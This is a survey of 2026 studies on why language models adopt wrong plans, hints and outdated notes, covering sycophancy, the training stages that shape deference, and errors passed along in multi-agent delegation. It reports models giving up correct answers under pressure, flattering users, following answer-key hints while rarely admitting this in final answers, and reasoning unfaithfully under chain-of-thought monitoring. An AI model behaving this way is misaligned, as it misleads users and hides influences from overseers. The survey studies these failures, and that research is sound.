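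Some studies of skill compare a model's results across questions instead of comparing models. *Pigeonholing*, by Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), reports that a model's initial competence on a problem is only weakly related to its accuracy after it sees a wrong answer. Three leading models attempted 43 spatial reasoning problems 50 times each, with and without a wrong answer in the conversation. When the user suggested the wrong answer, the rank correlation between accuracy with and without it was 0.22 for GPT-4.1, but 0.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are not weak correlations. For seven small models on science questions, the correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.61.

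Correlations between unaided scores and scores under bad advice are also hard to interpret, because they don't measure the size of the loss. Suppose a model adopts the wrong answer in half of its attempts at every problem. Its accuracy on each problem halves, so the problems keep their order and the correlation is close to 1, even though skill has given no protection. The 0.28 correlation in *Under the Influence* has the same weakness.

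Relative drops avoid this problem, and in *Pigeonholing* they favour the opposite view. The weakest model lost the largest share of its score when the user suggested a wrong answer:

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the wrong answer | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 41.3% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 68.6% | 19% |

Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the test favoured the stronger ones. The wrong answer was normally the model's own most common mistake, but on problems that the model always solved, it was a random number. Random numbers are easier to reject, and stronger models received more of them because they always solved more of the problems.

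Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the model least affected by wrong answers, but it was not reluctant to follow suggestions in general. Nam and colleagues had the user propose a correct but unusual solution to each of five programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the proposed approach in all 50 attempts on four of the problems, GPT-4.1 on three and Gemini 2.5 Pro on one. These solutions are among the few items in this group of studies that resemble a plan.

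Camassa and Shiller found no significant correlation between how well models kept to a fixed answer and their scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, or IFBench, a test of following instructions. When the instruction called for a real task, both correlations were positive, at 0.35 for GPQA (p = 0.24) and 0.55 for IFBench (p = 0.052). The evidence that skill doesn't matter therefore comes mostly from the fixed-answer half of the experiment, which is less realistic.

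### Comparisons that find a strong link

Vision models show a much closer link between skill and resistance. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 250 figures from scientific papers. The researchers first scored how well each model described the figures. They then added two or three false claims to some captions, and asked some questions that assumed a wrong value, mentioned a part of the figure that didn't exist, or requested information the figure didn't contain. They also blurred labels beyond recognition and asked the models to read them.

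| Model | Description quality (0–100) | Resistance to misleading questions (0–1) | Resistance to false captions (0–1) | Admitted that a label was unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.4 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.8 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 74.4 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 7% |
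| Gemma-3-27B | 69.1 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 8% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 62.2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 5% |

The paper reports rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.95 between description quality and its measures of behaviour. The models rank in almost the same order on resistance to misleading questions as on description quality. Among the three Qwen models, resistance follows measured skill more closely than size, since the 8B model describes figures better than the 30B model and also resists misleading questions better.

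Oamen and colleagues nevertheless emphasise the exceptions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro describe figures about equally well, but Gemini admits far more often that it can't read a label. Admitting ignorance is different from resisting bad advice, however, and the two models score the same on false captions, which are closer to a wrong plan. The researchers also argue that training explains reliance on captions, because they say Gemma describes figures less well than Phi-4 but resists false captions better. In their own results, Gemma does better at both.

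The link between skill and resistance is just as clear within a single model, when we compare the puzzles it can solve with those it can't. Yang and colleagues sorted puzzles by whether each model could solve them before the user applied any pressure. To classify a puzzle for one conversation, they used the model's first answers in 12 other conversations about it. A puzzle counted as solvable if at least 80% of those answers were right, and unsolvable if at most 20% were. This avoids regression to the mean, because they never used the same answer both to select a puzzle and to measure what happened next.

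On hard puzzle questions, models gave in to the wrong answer in 11 of 310 conversations (3.5%) when they could solve the puzzle, and in 114 of 321 (35.5%) when they could not. Claude Sonnet 5 gave in once in 80 conversations about puzzles it could solve and 13 times in 24 about puzzles it could not. Guo and colleagues found a similar contrast between settled and unsettled answers.

Even within one puzzle, models adopted the answer pushed on them more often when it was harder to check. Each puzzle had an easy question and a hard one based on the same list of clues, and all eight models gave in more often on the hard question, by 7.3 to 43.1 percentage points. The adoption rate reached 48.0% when ruling out the pushed answer took 12 or 16 clues.

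When Yang and colleagues reran two of the models with maximum reasoning, both became more skilled and neither followed a wrong plan on any reasoning question. GPT-5.6 Luna went from solving 24.4% of the hard puzzle questions to 98.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 69.9% to 100%. The rate at which Sonnet followed wrong plans fell from 19.2% to zero, but this overstates the effect because some of its longest attempts ran out of space. In conversations that finished under both settings, the rate fell by 7.8 points.

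More reasoning had no consistent effect on questions without a checkable answer. Sonnet's endorsement of personal choices fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, while Luna's stayed at about 90%, even though the two models had nearly equal puzzle skill.

### Outdated notes and the danger band

An agent that delegates work often passes on its notes, including conclusions it has since corrected. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, tested how this affects sub-agents of different sizes. The sub-agent had to add up items in a list or find the most common one, and it always had all the evidence it needed. The researchers compared three ways of handing over the work:

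- *Fresh start*: the sub-agent receives only the evidence.
- *Curated handoff*: it also receives the useful conclusion the parent agent reached.
- *Full inheritance*: it receives both of these, plus between 1 and 32 copies of a conclusion that the parent has replaced.

They used models from the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The first three columns of figures show accuracy, and the last two show how often the sub-agent gave the outdated answer:

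| Model | Fresh start | Curated handoff | Full inheritance, 32 copies | Outdated answer, 8 copies | Outdated answer, 32 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 53% | 82% | 53% | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 66% | 97% | 47% | 38% | 51% |
| Qwen3 4B | 82% | 100% | 97% | 2% | 3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85% | 100% | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

More accurate models gave the outdated answer far less often. The decline also appeared on two sets of reading questions, MuSiQue and HotpotQA, although the 8B model still followed the outdated note 24% of the time on MuSiQue. On the main tasks, the decline came mostly between the 1.7B and 4B models rather than steadily with size. The 14B model resisted best, even though it was less accurate than the 8B model when both started fresh.

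Without the notes, the two smallest models gave the outdated answer about a quarter of the time. Adding 32 copies of the notes raised that rate by 19 percentage points for the 0.6B model and 24 for the 1.7B model. The 4B and 8B models gave the outdated answer less often with the notes than without them.

Only the 1.7B model did significantly worse with full inheritance than with a fresh start. The net effect is the gain from the useful note minus the loss from the outdated copies:

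0.6B: 29 − 30 ≈ 0 points

1.7B: 31 − 50 = −19 points

4B: 18 − 3 = 15 points

The outdated notes also hurt the smallest model, but the useful note made up for the loss. Hu and Ramachandran call the range of skill in which the loss outweighs the gain a *danger band*. They ruled out length and repetition as causes of the loss. The 1.7B model gained 33 points over a fresh start when they replaced the outdated copies with neutral text, and 36 points when they repeated the correct note instead.

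Thirty-two copies of an old conclusion are unrealistic, and with eight copies the 1.7B model lost only 4 points. But the effect was stronger in a real handoff, where a parent agent wrote a note from incomplete data, had a chance to correct it, and passed the note and the attempted correction to a sub-agent running the same model. The 1.7B model did worse from the first copy onwards and lost 43 points with 32 copies. Some of that loss occurred because the 1.7B parent often failed to correct its note properly. In the 30 cases where it succeeded, the loss was 26 points, while the 4B and 8B models gained 13 and 14 points in such cases.

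### Equal accuracy, different reliance on notes

Hu and Ramachandran then varied the difficulty of the counting tasks so they could compare different models at the same accuracy. When the 1.7B and 4B models both scored about 86% with a fresh start, full inheritance lowered the 1.7B model's score by 9 points and raised the 4B model's by 14. When the 1.7B and 8B models both scored about 70% with a fresh start, the 1.7B model lost 12 points and the 8B model gained 27. The two models in each pair benefited about equally from the useful note, so the difference came from how they treated the outdated one.

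This is strong evidence that a baseline score does not determine how much a model relies on bad information, but weaker evidence that the difference comes from disposition. The two models had equal baseline scores only because the larger one was given harder tasks, so they were not equal in general ability. The larger model may have been better at comparing two notes, which is a form of discrimination.

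Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed a similar difference on counting tasks, although the 3B model lost only 3 points. The 1B model also lost accuracy, so the Llama results suggest a minimum size for resistance rather than a vulnerable middle range. Every size lost accuracy in at least one condition, and even the 8B model lost 14 points on a hard version of the adding task.

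The most informative test removed the useful note, leaving the sub-agent with all the evidence and only the outdated conclusion. The Qwen3 models gave the outdated answer 69%, 97%, 90% and 94% of the time, in order of size from 0.6B to 8B, and their accuracy fell by 33 to 78 points. The 4B and 8B models could solve more than 80% of these tasks from the evidence alone, but they mostly repeated the outdated conclusion when it was included.

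This condition is the closest of the three to receiving a single wrong plan, because the task was solvable and the notes offered no alternative. Here, larger models no longer resisted better than smaller ones. Their earlier resistance apparently came from comparing the notes with each other, not from redoing the work. An agent that receives one wrong diagnosis has no second diagnosis to compare it with, so it has to go back to the evidence. In XYEval, keeping the original advice beside the wrong suggestion helped little, which suggests that even a second opinion does not always protect stronger agents.

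Curated handoffs were the most reliable remedy. Compared with full inheritance of 32 copies of the outdated conclusion, they raised average accuracy across the four smaller Qwen3 models by 21.1 points on the main tasks, 10.4 on MuSiQue and 6.8 on HotpotQA. On the main tasks, the 1.7B model gained 50 points, but the 4B and 8B models gained only 2 or 3. These gains are upper limits because the researchers knew which conclusion was outdated and removed it perfectly.

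They also tried choosing the handoff by skill, giving a fresh start to models below 74% accuracy and full inheritance to the rest. This rule gained 4.8 points on the main tasks, lost 5.4 on MuSiQue and made almost no difference on HotpotQA. A skill cut-off that works on one kind of task may therefore fail on another, even with the same models.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because of which models they tested. The study of scientific figures included both Phi-4, which answered 8.6% of the reasoning questions correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 81.0%. With such a wide range, a link between skill and resistance is easy to see. The six models in *Under the Influence* had nearly equal skill, so differences between tasks could have hidden a real link.

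Differences in skill don't fully explain the chart study's results, where accuracy on clean charts ranged from 60.7% to 87.1%. The results probably also depend on whether the skill that solves the task exposes the error. A model that can read a scientific figure can detect a false caption, and one that can solve a puzzle can detect a suggested answer that contradicts a clue. But a web agent can read clean charts well and still fail to notice that a chart is distorted. Similarly, the skill that solves a task often doesn't expose an error in the plan for it.

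Comparing models also gives a different answer from comparing questions. Suppose two models never follow a wrong plan on a puzzle they can solve. One solves 70% of puzzles and follows the wrong plan on half of the rest, while the other solves 25% and follows it on a tenth of the rest. The first follows the wrong plan on 15% of all puzzles and the second on 7.5%, so the more skilled model looks less resistant even though being able to solve a puzzle fully protects both models.

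The hard puzzle questions showed a similar pattern. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 solved almost three times as many as GPT-5.6 Luna but gave in more often, in 19.2% of conversations versus 12.5%. When a model doesn't know the answer, its skill at the puzzle can't determine whether it defers, and models differ in how they respond. Deferring may be reasonable in such cases, as it is on unsettled questions.

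Results are mixed even among models from the same family, which share much of their training. The Qwen3 models become more resistant with size when they have two notes to compare. But clean accuracy and resistance are almost unrelated across the five Claude models in the chart study (a correlation of about 0.1), and the Qwen3-VL models don't improve steadily with size. The clearest improvement within a family is between very small models, from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, so we can infer little from it about whether one leading model will resist wrong plans better than another.

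### Which form of the claim survives

The strong form of the argument fails because skill does affect whether models adopt wrong plans. Weak models are often easier to mislead, and models seldom give up answers they can reliably work out. Even where a baseline score doesn't predict adoption, the remaining differences could come from another skill, such as recognising a distorted chart or comparing two notes, so the third premise doesn't follow from the second.

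The evidence better supports the narrower claim that, among capable models, a baseline score is a poor guide to which ones will follow bad guidance. Models with equal scores can differ considerably, as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on SWE-bench Pro are another example, and this one involves actual suggestions about how to do a task.

Disposition matters most when a model must decide whether to defer to guidance it cannot check, or can check only with great effort, and when it could check the guidance but doesn't, as with the Qwen3 models that repeated a single outdated note even though they had the evidence to correct it. In both situations, a higher baseline score may make little difference.

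## Where a model's tendency to follow comes from

Skill leaves much of the difference between capable models unexplained, so researchers have looked for causes in training. After pretraining, most assistants go through *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which they learn to imitate good responses to instructions. *Preference training* then teaches them to favour the better of two responses. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a program checks their answers to problems and rewards the correct ones. Developers often train a model on text written by another model, which is called *distillation*, and the new model may pick up the other model's habits.

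The best evidence about these causes comes from training the same model twice with one thing changed. Comparing the versions a developer saved after each training stage is less conclusive, because each stage changes many things at once. Comparing finished models from different developers is weaker still. None of the training studies used plans, so they too provide only indirect evidence about plan-following.

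### Preference training

Preference training is the usual suspect. Earlier research found that people who compare responses tend to prefer those that match the user's views, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). A model trained on such comparisons can learn to agree more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process mathematically. Agreement rises if, among the responses a model already gives, the agreeing ones earn more reward on average. For a small amount of training:

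change in agreement ≈ k × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for disagreeing)

Here p is the share of responses that agree before training, and k is the strength of the training. If p is 20%, k is 1 and the gap in reward is 0.5, agreement rises by about 8 percentage points. The gap could arise without anyone deliberately rewarding agreement, for example because the agreeing responses happen to be better written.

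Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found something similar in OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published a version from each training stage. The model first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. A user then objected without giving a reason, for example with "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The SFT version abandoned its correct answer in 12% of cases and the preference-trained version in 32%. Reinforcement learning left the rate about the same.

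Nearly half of the preference data paired a response from Qwen3-32B, marked as better, with one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues retrained OLMo on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%. Because only the labels changed, this is strong evidence that training OLMo to prefer the larger model's responses caused it to give in more often.

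A user corrected a fact in only 11 of the about 260,000 examples in the preference data, and the model never wrongly gave in. Training on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of the increase in wrongly giving in. OLMo therefore seems to have learned this behaviour mainly from the contrast between the writer of the preferred responses and the writer of the rejected ones. Six other preference methods had at least as large an effect.

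Preference training does not always increase agreement. Tülu 3 8B, another open model, gave in slightly less often after its developers trained it on preference data from a wider pool of models. When Blank and colleagues retrained it on preference pairs from the two Qwen models, the rate at which it gave in more than doubled.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open model lines on whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, echo a user's opinions, and flatter users who ask for personal advice:

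| Behaviour (%) | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Echoes an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
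| Flatters the user | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Three of the four were for OLMo 3, whose preference data Blank and colleagues had found to encourage agreement. Both studies found that Tülu gave in slightly less after its original preference training.

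Estimates of the size of the effect on OLMo differ. In the table, OLMo's rate of abandoning correct answers rose by only 3.3 points. The users in that test escalated through four kinds of rebuttal, including justifications and citations, and the SFT version already gave in 60.5% of the time. A bare objection is easier to resist, so testing with one may show differences between versions more clearly.

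### Training to follow instructions

The table also shows that during SFT, all three models became much more likely to echo opinions and flatter users, but less likely to abandon correct answers. The comparison with pretrained models is rough, because those models often don't respond to requests as an assistant would. SFT also teaches many things besides following instructions, so the changes don't isolate the effect of that training.

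Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy in each model, then measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. For every model, the four datasets that activated this pattern most strongly came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which used far more data than preference training. This suggests that the SFT data is a source of sycophancy, but the researchers did not retrain the models without those four datasets to see whether sycophancy fell.

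Some of the tendency probably develops before SFT. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model began to follow suggested answers within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. Pretrained models rarely gave up their own correct answer when a user merely challenged it, but post-trained models did. Following a suggested answer and yielding to an objection may therefore have different origins.

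Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested one kind of cue at every stage. Their study replicates earlier work on whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, reveals what influenced the answer. They placed metadata above each question that listed a wrong option as the answer. They gave the same 100 questions to four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, 20 times each. Without the cue, every version answered each question correctly at least half the time.

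| Version | Followed the cue | Increase over no cue, with reasoning | Increase over no cue, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 11% | 4 points | 11 points |
| After SFT | 19% | 19 points | 30 points |
| After preference training | 15% | 11 points | 9 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 10% | 7 points | 19 points |

The tendency to follow wrong plans peaked after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and fell at each later training stage. Dhoot and colleagues say SFT essentially creates the behaviour, but they concede that the result from the pretrained model is weak evidence. The pretrained model needed a special prompt with worked examples, and it sometimes copied the planted letter without reasoning or rambled and guessed. The decline after SFT is better supported, although it comes from one model line.

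The SFT version often worked out the right answer, noticed a different answer planted in the metadata, and gave the planted one anyway. This is a clear sign of disposition, because the model had already found the correct answer. After preference training, the model followed the cue less often, but when it did, it tended to argue for the planted answer as if it were its own, much as some agents in XYEval did with wrong suggestions.

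The final version followed the cue more readily when it had to answer without reasoning. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taught the model to resist the cue by reasoning, without making it less inclined to accept one.

The main part of the study covers 11 finished models and shows that inability can easily be mistaken for willingness to follow. Simple hints stated the wrong answer outright, while complex hints made the model calculate it. For instance, the model might have to add the positions of X and D in the alphabet, counting A as 0, and take the remainder after dividing by 4. The sum is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the hinted option is C.

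The original study included questions that the models could not answer. Dhoot and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. They tested only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with and without this filter. The filter roughly halved the rate at which the model followed complex hints but hardly changed the rate for simple ones. At least for this model, not knowing the answer partly explains why it followed complex hints, but not why it followed simple ones.

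### Continuing from misleading reasoning

In some systems, one model continues another's unfinished reasoning. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) used two tests to measure how well 15 open models could do this.

The recovery test starts with a question that the model can solve. The researchers cut off its reasoning partway, added "Wait. Let me think" and the beginning of some reasoning about a different question, and let the model carry on. By default they took the inserted text from the same model, but text from other models had nearly the same effect. In the guidance test, the model faces a problem that it solves at most once in eight attempts, and it starts from part of a stronger model's correct reasoning. The table gives maths results for some of the models:

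| Model | Benchmark score (%) | Recovered from misleading reasoning (%) | Solved with guidance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 6.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 8.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 9.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | not tested |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | not tested |

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a model recovers, but the results don't show that skill makes recovery worse. Li and Goyal report that stronger models are often more fragile. AM-Thinking-32B, the best model on the maths benchmarks, was the second worst at recovering, while the small Qwen3-1.7B almost always recovered. Across all 15 models, though, the correlation between benchmark score and recovery is only about −0.2, and it disappears without AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B. On coding tasks it is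 about −0.4, which could still be chance with 14 models.

With guidance, no model solved more than 9.2% of the hard maths problems, even though 18.6% of the guiding texts contained the right answer. When guided on problems they could solve alone, the models succeeded nearly every time, so the unfamiliar style of the other model's reasoning was not the obstacle. We cannot combine the two tests to calculate discrimination because the recovery test uses easy problems and the guidance test uses very hard ones.

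The inserted reasoning also differs from a plausible but wrong plan because it concerns a different question. Many models apparently failed because they lost track of the task. When the researchers kept the model's opening paragraph, which usually restates the problem, AM-Thinking-32B's recovery rate rose from 33.4% to 57.1% and R1-Qwen-1.5B's from 60.6% to 89.5%.

### Changing recovery through training

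Li and Goyal then ran three controlled experiments with small Qwen2.5 models on maths problems. The first tested whether a model inherits its teacher's weakness, by training copies of the same model on correct solutions from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The copies had similar benchmark scores, but those taught by AM-Thinking-32B recovered significantly less often. Removing incorrect solutions from the training data would not have prevented this, because there were none.

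Distillation can pass on other dispositions. *Imprinting* (2026) trained student models on ordinary tasks using outputs from harm-avoiding, harm-accepting and unmodified versions of the same teacher. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, all three students became better at the task and shifted towards their teacher's attitude to harm. With a Mistral teacher, the shift was weaker and depended more on the student.

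In their second experiment, Li and Goyal further trained the models taught by AM-Thinking-32B, using reinforcement learning on checkable maths problems. Recovery improved by 15.3% to 28.9% and benchmark scores by 5.4% to 7.6%, and the gap with the other teachers' students closed. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that imitation exposes a model only to successful reasoning, while reinforcement learning also exposes it to failed attempts and rewards it for recovering.

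Comparing finished models did not reveal this benefit. Those trained with reinforcement learning, including AM-Thinking-32B, did not consistently recover better than the others. The comparison also wrongly suggested that small datasets cause fragility, because LIMO-32B, which learned from only 817 carefully chosen examples, recovered poorly. In the third experiment, models trained on small datasets were not always worse at recovering, but their recovery varied greatly between versions with similar benchmark scores.

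Reinforcement learning on checkable answers does not make models more resistant to every kind of influence. In the OLMo 3 line that Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested, the rate of echoing users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during this stage of training. Rewarding correct maths or code does not directly train a model to disagree with a user about politics or philosophy.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reach a more favourable view of skill. They altered the reasoning of nine open models, for instance by inserting a false fact or a wrong step, and found that the models usually still reached the right answer. Larger models recovered better. When one model took over another's altered reasoning, the result depended almost entirely on which model finished the job. QwQ-32B usually solved at least 97% of the problems,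 whichever of three models had started them, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 65% to 68%.

von Recum and colleagues conclude that overall capability is the main factor. However, they swapped reasoning among only three models of very different sizes, and most of their alterations changed a single step. Li and Goyal inserted a fifth of a whole chain of reasoning, which gives a model much more to ignore. Both studies found that early disruptions do the most damage.

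Recovery also depended on whether models habitually expressed doubt. They often wrote "wait" or something similar soon after an alteration. Rewording the earlier reasoning to sound more confident, without changing its meaning, roughly halved these expressions of doubt and lowered accuracy. Adding "Wait" after unrelated reasoning near the start raised by 20.5 percentage points the share of logic problems that models usually solved. As with XYEval's general warning, some models evidently had the skill they needed but did not stop to use it.

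### One trait or several

If training produces a single tendency to follow, the same models should be easily led whatever form the guidance takes. The ranking of models in XYEval changes between benchmarks, which counts against a single tendency, as does the influence of planted hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, each with and without six kinds of hint towards a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer.

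The average influence rate ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B, although the two models had similar accuracy without hints (86.8% and 84.6%). The least accurate model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, had one of the lower influence rates, at 26.3%. These differences seem to reflect disposition more than skill, but Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the changes in the models' answers may be due to chance.

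The kind of hint mattered even more than the model. Dividing the number of influenced answers by the number of trials gives the following approximate rates:

| Hint towards the wrong answer | Answers it changed |
|---|---|
| Comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 54% |
| Matches what the automatic grader expects | 47% |
| Is the view of a Stanford professor | 34% |
| Appears as the answer in the question's metadata | 26% |
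| Is what the model chose in an earlier conversation | 11% |
| Appears first in the list of options | 3% |

The two most influential hints refer to an answer key. Models trained by reinforcement learning earn rewards for matching one, which might make them especially responsive to such hints. But all 12 models had gone through reinforcement learning, so there is no comparison group. The unauthorised-access hint also included an instruction to use the information.

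Users would often not notice this influence. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned an influential hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only about 28.6% in their final answers.

Researchers have also asked models about their tendencies. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 25 models rate each statement 30 times for how well it described their typical behaviour. The answers fell into five factors. One of them, Deference, covers staying within the scope of a request, treating instructions as fixed and withholding judgement. Each model's Deference score was very consistent across sets of repetitions.

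A consistent score may still not predict behaviour. Human raters judged how much each model deferred to the user in its replies to 20 everyday requests. The correlation between self-reported and rated deference was −0.10 (95% interval −0.54 to 0.23). Every model's self-reported deference was below 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, so there was little variation to compare with behaviour.

For Deference, this is weak evidence of a gap between the models' own descriptions and the raters' judgments, because the raters often disagreed about what counted as deferring. With such noisy ratings, even a perfect questionnaire could have reached a correlation of only about 0.55. The evidence is better for Guardedness, a factor about caution and refusal. Raters agreed more about which models were guarded, yet the correlation between their ratings and the models' own descriptions was still −0.14.

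The Deference factor also leaves out the statements closest to following a wrong plan. One of them describes deferring to the user's approach despite believing that another would work better. The models' answers to it grouped with Responsiveness, a factor about adapting to the user's needs, and models that scored high on Responsiveness tended to reject the statement. Even an accurate general deference score might therefore not show how a model treats a plan. Contreras also found that short scenario questions ranked the models in an order unrelated to their ranking from direct statements on the same topics.

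## Plans and notes written by other AI agents

Most of the wrong guidance described so far came from researchers or simulated users. In multi-agent systems, much of the guidance comes from other agents. An orchestrator can write a mistaken diagnosis into a sub-agent's brief, as in the example of the Django forms, and the sub-agent then receives it as its task. A planning agent may save a list of steps in a file for other agents to carry out. An agent that works for a long time runs out of room for its own history, so it replaces most of that history with a summary and continues from there, a step developers call *compaction*. Agents that share a project can also read each other's finished work, and a solution that passed the tests becomes an example of how to do the job.

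Plans and notes written by other AI agents usually leave out how the agent reached its claims. An agent may guess in its reasoning that a form is at fault, then write a brief that presents the guess as fact. Language models write up guesses as fluently as tested findings, so it is hard for the next agent to tell them apart by style. To find the weak premise, that agent has to check the evidence, which it may not have. Even a stronger agent can do worse by following a weaker model's plans. When GPT-6 Astra did so, its score fell to the weaker model's level.

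### Mistakes that models find convincing

A variant of the Monty Hall problem shows how a fluent argument can hide a false premise. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the car is opens a losing door. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) uses a version in which the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host can't tell the sheep apart and opens a door that hides one of them, which turns out to be the ordinary one.

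Now the contestant should stay. If the first choice was the valuable sheep (a chance of 1/3), the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If it was the car (also 1/3), the host revealed the ordinary sheep only half the time, for a combined chance of 1/6. The first choice can't have been the ordinary sheep, because the host revealed it. Staying therefore wins with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3. Several models still recommended switching. An argument for switching can follow the textbook proof almost word for word, and its only flaw is the unstated premise that the host never reveals the prize.

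Avena and colleagues then added wrong hints to a set of 20 counterintuitive probability problems. They tested 16 models and settings from eight developers, which averaged 59% without hints:

| Hint | Average relative drop |
|---|---|
| Wrong number, chosen to match a typical human mistake | 11% |
| The same number with a flawed justification by the researchers | 7% |
| Wrong answer and justification from a model's earlier attempt | 34% |

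The researchers suggest that models find each other's errors persuasive because these errors resemble correct answers in language and structure. But the choice of error could explain the damage equally well. For each problem, the researchers took the AI-written hint from the best-performing model that had got it wrong, so the hint pointed to a mistake that a strong model had already made and that others may have been prone to make anyway. Under either explanation, the 34% is the most relevant figure for plans, because a wrong plan from an AI planner is also a real mistake by a capable model.

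Deference to AI sources cannot explain the result, because every hint began with "My take", as if it were the user's opinion. In the tests of source labels, models also followed an answer less often when it was attributed to another AI assistant than to an expert.

Avena and colleagues report that AI-written justifications affected every model they tested and that extended reasoning gave no clear protection. Robustness was only weakly related to skill. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus did well without hints but were among the most vulnerable, while Gemini 3 Flash was the least affected. However, the study compared models by percentage points lost instead of relative drops, which makes skilled models look more vulnerable. It also used only 20 problems, too few to rank 16 configurations reliably.

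### Briefs with invented details

A brief can go wrong before any sub-agent has started work. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models to look up sets of facts, such as the release years of five books. In one setup, a single agent searched the web itself. In the others, an orchestrator without web access wrote a brief for each fact and sent it to an executor that could search. Some facts dated from before the models' training data ended and some from after:

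| Setup | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No web access | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with web access | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator that may delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Orchestrator that must delegate | 77% | 66% |

The orchestrator and the executor were always the same model, so a weaker executor can't explain the loss. One cause was that orchestrators added details the user had not given. When GPT-5 had to delegate, it nearly always specified what kind of work a title referred to, such as a novel or a film. These additions were correct 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for newer books, which GPT-5 could not have known about. When GPT-5 searched for the newer books itself, 63% of its additions were correct.

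Sometimes the wrong details turned the user's question into a different one. A user wanted the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5's brief to its executor was about a song with the same title, and the executor correctly gave the song's release year, 2015. This executor never received the user's question, so nothing in its input showed that the brief was wrong.

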